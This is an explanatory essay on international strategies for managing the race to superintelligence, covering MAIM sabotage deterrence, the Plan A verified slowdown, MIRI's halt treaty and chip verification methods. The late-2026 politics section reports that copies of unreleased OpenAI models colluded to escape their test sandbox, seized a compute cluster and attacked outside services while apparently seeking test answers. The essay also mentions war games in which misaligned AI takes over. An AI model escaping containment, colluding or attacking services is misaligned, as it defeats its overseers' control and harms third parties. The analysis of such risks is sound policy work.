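These aims can conflict, because security that keeps criminals from stealing model weights also keeps out foreign spies, who under MAIM are supposed to see what a project is doing. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS notes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore advise against the top level of the five-level security scale. Forgoing that level would be a serious risk, because the thieves might be people whom nobody can deter.

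### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage to learn whether it has anything to fear, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could then attack data centres openly over computer networks, and after that bomb them and the power stations that supply them. The highest step is attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney's list includes hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, and setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across the continent.

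Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The cheap attack on a data centre that an operator described to Harris and Harris fits this view.

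But disabling one building is much easier than stopping a national effort. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The American lead in hardware makes sabotage even harder for China. If the United States has 16 times China's training compute, it could lose 90% of it and still have more than China.

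Earlier sabotage campaigns mostly only delayed the programmes they targeted. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, which made heavy water for the German nuclear programme, and the Germans had the plant working again within months. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme.

### A three-month warning and a two-month step

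Suppose a country needs two months of fully automated research to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival needs three months to find out that the research has started. The rival would find out a month too late to carry out its threat of sabotage, however good its missiles are.

A country threatening sabotage could set its red line earlier than Hendrycks's main one, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that a country could approach this in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Anthropic's experience suggests the same. AI already speeds up its research considerably while people still direct the work, and there may be no particular day when the change to full automation happens.

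Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But a vague red line is more useful against an attack on the power grid, which everyone would notice, than against research inside a data centre, where the state making the threat may not know that anything has happened.

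Abecassis would rather draw the line at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres. If the country first needs six months to install its chips, and the rival treats the installation as the offence, the rival still has five months to act even if it takes three months to notice. But the threat would then also cover data centres meant for ordinary business, and the world would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

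The decisive step may also take longer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If it takes a year, a rival that discovers the project after three months has nine months to respond. Three months may be only an average. If the project is equally likely to be discovered on any day, the chance of discovery within two months is about 49% (1 − e^(−2/3)). A cautious government might not take that risk, although some of the discoveries would come too late for the rival to attack.

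Inspections could reveal a rival's progress sooner, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to set the red line early, at the construction of a large data centre, which satellites can watch without anyone's permission.

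Sabotage could also slow a project before the rival knows exactly what the project is doing. If constant interference halved the country's speed, the two-month step would take four months, and the rival would find out a month before the step was complete. In war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, but both sides kept making progress. Abecassis had not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game.

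A month would be too short for the rival to escalate gradually. If it spent two weeks on covert sabotage, two on open cyberattacks and two on a final round of talks, six weeks would pass before it could launch a missile. To act within a month, it would have to skip some of the steps that give the other side a chance to stop.

Late detection also makes it hard to reward a country for halting its project. If the country gives in and halts, it could restart in secret and finish before its rival noticed. The rival would therefore be safer if it destroyed the chips anyway, and a country that expects this has little reason to halt.

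### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

Even reliable sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses essentially as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If the chance that sabotage stops it is p, trying is worth

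100(1 − p) − 10,

which is above zero until p reaches 90%. If the rival would also do another 100 of damage whenever it stopped the project, trying would stop paying at 45%. This is why Abecassis expects states to add attacks on other targets to the threat. Punishment of that kind makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it is much more likely to lead to a general war. A risk-averse government might give up at a lower p than these figures suggest, though one that thought its survival was at stake might not give up at all.

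Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all negotiation, its rivals would at least have a clearer idea of its intentions. Even with these advantages, the rivals would still have to decide whether to start a war.

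This kind of deterrence also requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the main governments must already believe in MAIM, and compare the danger to a nuclear crisis in which someone has not been informed. Many specialists are unconvinced. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) gives MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the technology does, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

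Delaney estimates the probability of each step, using China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. But anyone who recommends MAIM has to weigh the risk that the United States won't back down against the chance that it will.

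### Hidden submarines and hidden data centres

The analogy with nuclear weapons is misleading in one important way. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, and it hides its weapons so that they survive to carry out the threat. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop its rival from gaining an advantage, so it has to find and disable AI projects that the rival is hiding.

Concealment and dispersal strengthen nuclear deterrence but weaken MAIM. A nuclear power may need only one surviving submarine to retaliate, whereas a country trying to stop a rival's AI project must disable every site that could finish the decisive research. If there are five such sites and it has an independent 90% chance of disabling each, its chance of disabling all five is only 59%. The problem is worse for automated research than for training a single large model, because copies of an AI researcher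 can run in many different places.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, finds MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say this applies the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on pre-emption and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

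The comparison with attacks on nuclear programs is partly fair, but it isn't encouraging. When the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, it knew where they were, partly thanks to years of international inspections. Even so, for months afterwards inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

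### Exposing data centres or protecting them

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats objections he had raised earlier with Rehman and another RAND colleague. They think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

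Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they argue that the race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as coercive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. Their answer is reasonable if governments would attack even without MAIM, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine of preparing to attack adds a danger of its own.

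Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. They would hide, disperse and harden their data centres, so that neither could expect a first strike to work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

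This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires, and the choice between them depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with rapid gains in some fields and slow ones in others. No single step would then justify an attack, and well-protected data centres would keep the peace. But if a few months of automated research could produce a decisive advantage, the same protection would make it impossible to stop whoever started first. A frightened rival might not believe the promise of restraint and might attack before the protection was complete.

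Governments are likely to protect their data centres anyway, to guard against theft and terrorism. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that as security improves and AI fixes more software flaws, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving only missiles. A state might then fire at a data centre it wrongly believed to contain its rival's best model. They add that a long standoff could encourage countries to train AI to outwit powerful enemies, which might make the AI more inclined to seek power. But they also think a race would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which is more dangerous.

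### Compute that several states can switch off

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would make detection and sabotage easier by having an international body gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there for all its members. The sites would be far from cities and other important targets. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could act together to switch off the chips remotely. If the off-switches failed, a state with suitable missiles could still destroy a site with few deaths.

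The low threshold is meant to stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project. With ten equal members, any three could halt it. If each member independently had an even chance of voting to stop the project, it would be stopped about 95% of the time, compared with 38% if six votes were needed. The members' own switches also protect them from the international body, which would otherwise be an attractive target for anyone planning a coup. But three members could also threaten to turn off everyone's AI to win an unrelated dispute, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could do the same.

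In the earlier example, inspectors inside the data centre might notice forbidden research within days instead of three months. Members could stop the research without firing a weapon, and a country that had halted its work could prove that it had. The scheme would not help with a secret data centre outside it, where a two-month project would still finish before a three-month search.

The United States also has little obvious reason to join while it has so much more compute than anyone else. European countries could start the body on their own, but their switches would then control few of the chips that matter. If the United States and China agreed to join, they would already have most of a treaty, and sabotage would be the means of enforcing it.

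### How long the threat could hold

MAIM gets weaker with time even if it works at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it would be hard to stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips, because this work doesn't depend on large data centres in known places. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. After two years it would need about 11,000 chips, and after five about 400, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI down but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

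Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system based on verification. They argue that governments won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could supply one.

If the standoff added a 2% chance of catastrophic war each year, a ten-year standoff would be worthwhile only if it reduced a 30% one-off risk from superintelligence to below about 14%. It might easily achieve that if it gave alignment researchers several more years to work, but probably wouldn't if both sides merely improved their cyberweapons.

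MAIM can therefore delay the danger but not end it, because each government would still rely on being able to find and wreck what the other was building. Delaney thinks whether the standoff lasted would depend crucially on verification, since a government that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to cheat first. Delaney recommends verification research to both supporters and critics of MAIM, because a government will need some way to show that it has stopped even if nobody ever attacks a data centre.

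## Slowing down under a verified agreement

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner doubts that any AI treaty could hold. He argues that a government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. It would be tempted to cheat, and would expect its rival to be tempted too. This is the problem of breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain an advantage before others can respond. He adds that climate treaties have struggled even though the problem they address looks much easier.

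Aschenbrenner accepts that arms control can work when cheating gains little. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated large cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 500 more, its rival can still retaliate, so the extra warheads are nearly useless. If both had scrapped every warhead, the same 500 would give the country that cheated a monopoly. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as total disarmament, because a country with a secret crash programme could overtake all those that had kept to the treaty.

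As with the threat of sabotage, much depends on whether others could notice and respond before the cheat won.

### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to solve this problem is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

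The scenario assumes that a future American president wants a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China might accept because it has similar worries about AI. He adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

In 2029 the two countries stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections. They send inspectors to the few factories that make advanced chips and use sales records to trace the chips already in use. Nearly all of these chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

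Companies then resume development under a ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same time. The companies publish their training methods and what they are doing in their research data centres, but customers' conversations stay private. Since everyone can read the research and nobody may exceed the ceiling, several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.

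In the mid-2030s both countries pause again, once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Superintelligence follows in 2040 if the work succeeds, and the pause can continue if it doesn't.

Each country must also be able to destroy the compute that the other builds after the deal. Chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival government. New data centres would also be built abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before it.

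This slowdown would still transform the world very quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, economic growth in the scenario reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap it at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone receives a dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These figures depend on the assumption that AI can accelerate the economy this much.

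Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they do, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### What a cheat could gain

A country could cheat by using hidden chips. The AI Futures Project imagined a secret Chinese project running on smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how quickly it could progress. A defence of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

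Kokotajlo has a clever reply to people who think a small secret project would be much faster. If a tiny share of the world's compute could produce superintelligence in two years, the companies with most of the compute could probably do it in a few months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than it looks. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, governments can control progress by controlling chips. This is a good reason for people who fear secret projects to fear an unregulated race as well, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold.

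Better algorithms could also help a project that violated the agreement. If methods improved threefold a year, a project with one-thirtieth of the compute would make up the difference in a little over three years. It could use published research, including techniques that regulators had judged too dangerous to use. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if the limits on software research work and the chip count is accurate.

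Cheating would be much faster inside the declared data centres than outside them, because they contain nearly all the compute. To expose it, Plan A relies on publishing continuously updated activity logs, which competitors, scientists and foreign governments could all check for violations. An auditor who visited once a month would leave the company a month to cheat between visits, and might mistake dangerous training for safety research. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He disagrees, but he also thinks full publication is probably the part of the plan governments are least likely to accept.

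Letting several countries reach similar levels of AI capability also reduces the reward for cheating. Each side would have a large stock of very capable AI, much as each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a small secret programme would add little. The comparison fails if a single superintelligence could defeat any number of expert-level AIs, as Aschenbrenner fears. Plan A would then depend on detecting a secret programme before it built a superintelligence.

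### How inspectors could check

Governments don't need anyone's permission to watch large data centres by satellite or to look for unusual electricity use, chip shipments and large payments. Employees can also report a hidden site.

If a country lets inspectors in, they can count its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. If factory records show that a country received a million chips and inspectors find 985,000, the missing 15,000 might be in a secret project, or smugglers might have sold them to a buyer unknown to the government.

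Smuggling could therefore wreck an agreement that both sides want. Kokotajlo points out that China might be unable to prove its honesty because it doesn't know where its own chips are. He would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them, since badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones, but the two jobs produce different traffic. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange huge updates to the model, whereas a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training would then be too slow to be practical. But researchers have trained models with much less communication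 by compressing the updates and sending them rarely, so this limit would not be enough by itself to prevent training.

Inspectors could also record the traffic and rerun a random sample of it on a separate computer. If the approved model produced an answer, the rerun should give the same result. If inspectors rerun one answer in 1,000, a company that disguises 5,000 pieces of forbidden work as answers has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). But the inspectors' computer might expose the company's methods and customers' messages. Publishing the research, as Plan A requires, would resolve the concern about methods but not the one about messages.

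Hardware-enabled guarantees would build some of the checks into the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes changes to chip design that would help governments monitor and control how AI developers use their compute. A chip might run only with a regularly renewed code, as in Plan A, or prove roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it.

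Satellites, chip counts and cameras work today, but most methods for checking what chips are doing are still in trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which records and reruns the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Alexander says the equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

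Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The harder problem is designing a chip that resists tampering by a government that owns it and can take it apart. Until such a chip exists, inspectors will probably need to stay in the data centres.

### Stopping for as long as it takes

Plan A lets AI keep improving. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead stop dangerous development until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

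- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train without permission.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the training used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high.

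The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take two to four years to reach the upper limit, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore have to combine many small sites, which would make the project slower and easier to discover.

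Better algorithms would make such limits less effective every year, so the treaty also restricts AI research. This makes the halt much more intrusive, because ideas don't need a data centre and inspectors can't count them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that authoritarian governments might gain new opportunities, but they think racing is worse.

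They also want nearly every country to join. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. The United States and China would lead the coalition, offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions if that failed.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait for decades. Governments may abandon the agreement, as they have abandoned nuclear deals. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Anyone with hidden chips would also have more time to produce a dangerous AI, and ordinary computers might eventually become powerful enough to train one. Preventing that could require surveillance that Alexander considers authoritarian.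 Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue during the wait.

Some people already worry about controls on ordinary computers. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that the rules would stop her husband from ever again buying a useful home computer. Another replied that Plan A suggests such restrictions only if demand for home computing grows rapidly. That is reassuring for the next few years, but better algorithms could make the same home computer more dangerous even if demand does not grow.

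Kokotajlo would prefer something like MIRI's treaty if he thought governments could keep an agreement stable for decades. He also recommends it to anyone who expects regulators to approve dangerous AI by mistake, which he considers the most likely way for Plan A to fail. The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on whether one expects governments to be better at keeping a long ban or at judging a series of increasingly capable AIs.

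### Slowing down only if certain dangers appear

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a more cautious policy it calls pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to use, making further automated research safer, or protecting society from new dangers.

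AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP thinks the risks are serious but poorly understood, and looks for measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out small. It warns that without a prepared plan, a frightening incident could lead to a crude response, such as a ban on all new data centres.

This would give up fewer of AI's benefits than MIRI's halt, and it is easier to start, because the United States can gather information and develop monitoring equipment without China's consent. But it leaves the hardest decisions for later. Someone would have to choose the thresholds, and a company might go far past one before officials acted. IFP also wants tighter controls on chip exports, partly to give the United States more time and bargaining power. China might see these controls as proof that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

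### If the race starts again

The strongest criticism of Plan A is that if it fails after several years, the intelligence explosion that follows could be much faster. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A restrains software while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks (365 days divided by 5²). In 2040, it could take about 14 hours.

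This revives Aschenbrenner's objection. A country that broke the deal openly, or falsified its published logs, might win before anyone could stop it. Its rival would have to detect the breach, decide what to do and disable the data centres within a few days.

The rival might also choose not to act. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, so the same fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks could protect the country that cheated first. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

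China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. If both countries destroyed the new data centres, they would be left with stored chips equal to what each had before the deal, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. It would have ruined its economy and worsened its position in the race that followed.

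Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI could destroy the data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy without any human decision. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite an early attack even without automation. He also objects that the scenario treats the host countries merely as convenient locations. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer. Mongolia, for instance, could ask in return for part ownership and the ability to see what was happening inside.

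Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be very costly, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. He concedes that a future American president might go ahead with superintelligence and that other countries might not dare to stop it. But he thinks those countries would hold back only if they believed the AI was probably safe, and by then the world would have had years to study the question. This is a reasonable argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestricted race, but a less convincing answer to Davidson, because leaders might also hold back out of indecision or to protect their economies.

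Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then failed, countries would need years to build the compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. Governments could allow more data centres later, but if they started with Plan A, they would find it very hard to get rid of the ones they had built.

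Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant but gives several reasons for preferring his own. People can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. New kinds of software are also more likely than extra copies of a familiar model to defeat existing safety methods. Extra compute could also make safer but less efficient designs practical. If an alignment method made AI ten times less efficient, a world whose compute was growing quickly could make up the difference in a year or two.

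Davidson admits that better software would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware, and isn't sure which plan is safer. Freezing compute seems to protect better against a sudden breakout, while Plan A seems better for alignment research. There is a stronger case for starting with the freeze, because governments could relax it once they had tested the inspections.

The AI Futures Project has also tried out these plans in about a hundred war games. Those that started with an agreement like Plan A ended much better on average. But in about two games, governments restricted compute without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could study advanced AI, so alignment made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. Because the people who designed the plan also ran the games, the games are more useful for finding possible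 failures than for showing that the plan works.

### Starting without China

Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had begun with American regulation. China would be more likely to take an American proposal seriously if the United States had already accepted costly limits on its own companies. Waiting for a treaty is also risky because AI may fully automate its own research sooner than expected. His median estimate is 2028, a year before the deal in the scenario.

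He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. In November his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) made a more specific proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* would have companies disclose how they use their compute and independent auditors check the disclosures. Starting in January 2027, a 15% cap on compute for research into new capabilities would delay the intelligence explosion by roughly a year. Larsen and Dean consider that too short to solve the problem but long enough to help put a more durable agreement in place.

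The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown would also leave China with less capable models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar case, and concludes that with limits on compute the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

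That could allow a modest slowdown, but not a decade of alignment research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This plan accepts part of Aschenbrenner's argument by keeping the lead in reserve, but it seeks a settlement before using the lead to win.

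### The politics of a slowdown in late 2026

In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo says a model was looking for the answers to its test.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, which probably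 made it easier to sign.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but that no single company can risk going first. Agreeing among themselves to slow down is legally risky. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A law that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to make a deal with each other.

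Both governments rejected a slowdown before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and some people in China saw the proposals as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Altman had suggested that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

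The meeting did not change Trump's mind. Two days after it began, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not cooperate with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

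Trump's reasoning fits Kokotajlo's guess that the United States may be harder to persuade than China because it is ahead. China may also refuse as long as it expects to win in the long run. But Kokotajlo thinks the leading country has more reason to accept limits on AI than it had to accept them on nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that a country's own missiles are very unlikely to turn on it and that a president could hardly use them to become a dictator, but superintelligence might make either disaster possible.

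The companies have since taken small steps. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, though smaller research projects would continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Amodei also wants federal legislation, with risk assessments before each training run and independent evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists among the proposals a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

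Washington could prepare for an agreement even while Trump refuses to negotiate one. IFP wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and offer prizes for better monitoring equipment. If that equipment takes two years to develop, work would have to start in 2027 for it to be ready by 2029, when Plan A's deal begins.

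## What a lasting order would have to provide

Plan A would delay superintelligence for about ten years, and MIRI's treaty might delay it for several decades. Later generations would still face the same danger unless governments used the time to build a post-transition order, a lasting arrangement of power, rules and enforcement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI ask how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction.

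They collect about 400 research questions on four strategies, and rate how much of each danger every strategy involves.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies in charge, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

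Barnett and Scher do not give any strategy a low risk rating for lock-in, in which a political or moral arrangement becomes practically impossible to change. They favour a halt, so their ratings are hardly neutral, but they concede that a halt is not a complete strategy.

The strategies for surviving the transition could end in different ways. A national project might end with one country dominating the rest. Leaving AI to companies could lead to the same result, to defences so good that other people's AI is no threat, or to a verified agreement. A halt might give way to an international laboratory that develops AI slowly. Threats of sabotage don't lead to a safe outcome by themselves. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

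### Six conditions for stability

The dangers of the transition period imply six conditions for a stable order:

- No state gains by striking first, even while power is shifting.
- Nobody can secretly build an AI that escapes control or overwhelms everyone else.
- Defences keep up with weapons that small groups can afford.
- People can trust the AI systems that help to enforce the rules.
- No faction can take over those systems or the people who run them.
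- People can correct mistakes, including mistakes in the rules.

People alone would probably be too slow to police AI that thinks many times faster than they do, so governments would need AI to help with enforcement. But that AI might be unreliable, and whoever controls it might use it to rule everyone else.

Being able to correct mistakes makes the other conditions less demanding. Suppose each of the other five has a 1% chance of failing in any decade, independently of the rest. The chance that none fails in a century is about 61%. If people could repair nine failures in ten before the damage became irreversible, the chance of avoiding irreversible damage for the century would be about 95%.

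Some of the conditions conflict, since inspectors able to find every hidden AI project could probably also find every dissident.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew out of an earlier American offer to share peaceful nuclear technology. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) quotes President Eisenhower's 1953 warning to the United Nations of nuclear-armed nations "doomed malevolently to eye each other indefinitely across a trembling world".

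The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

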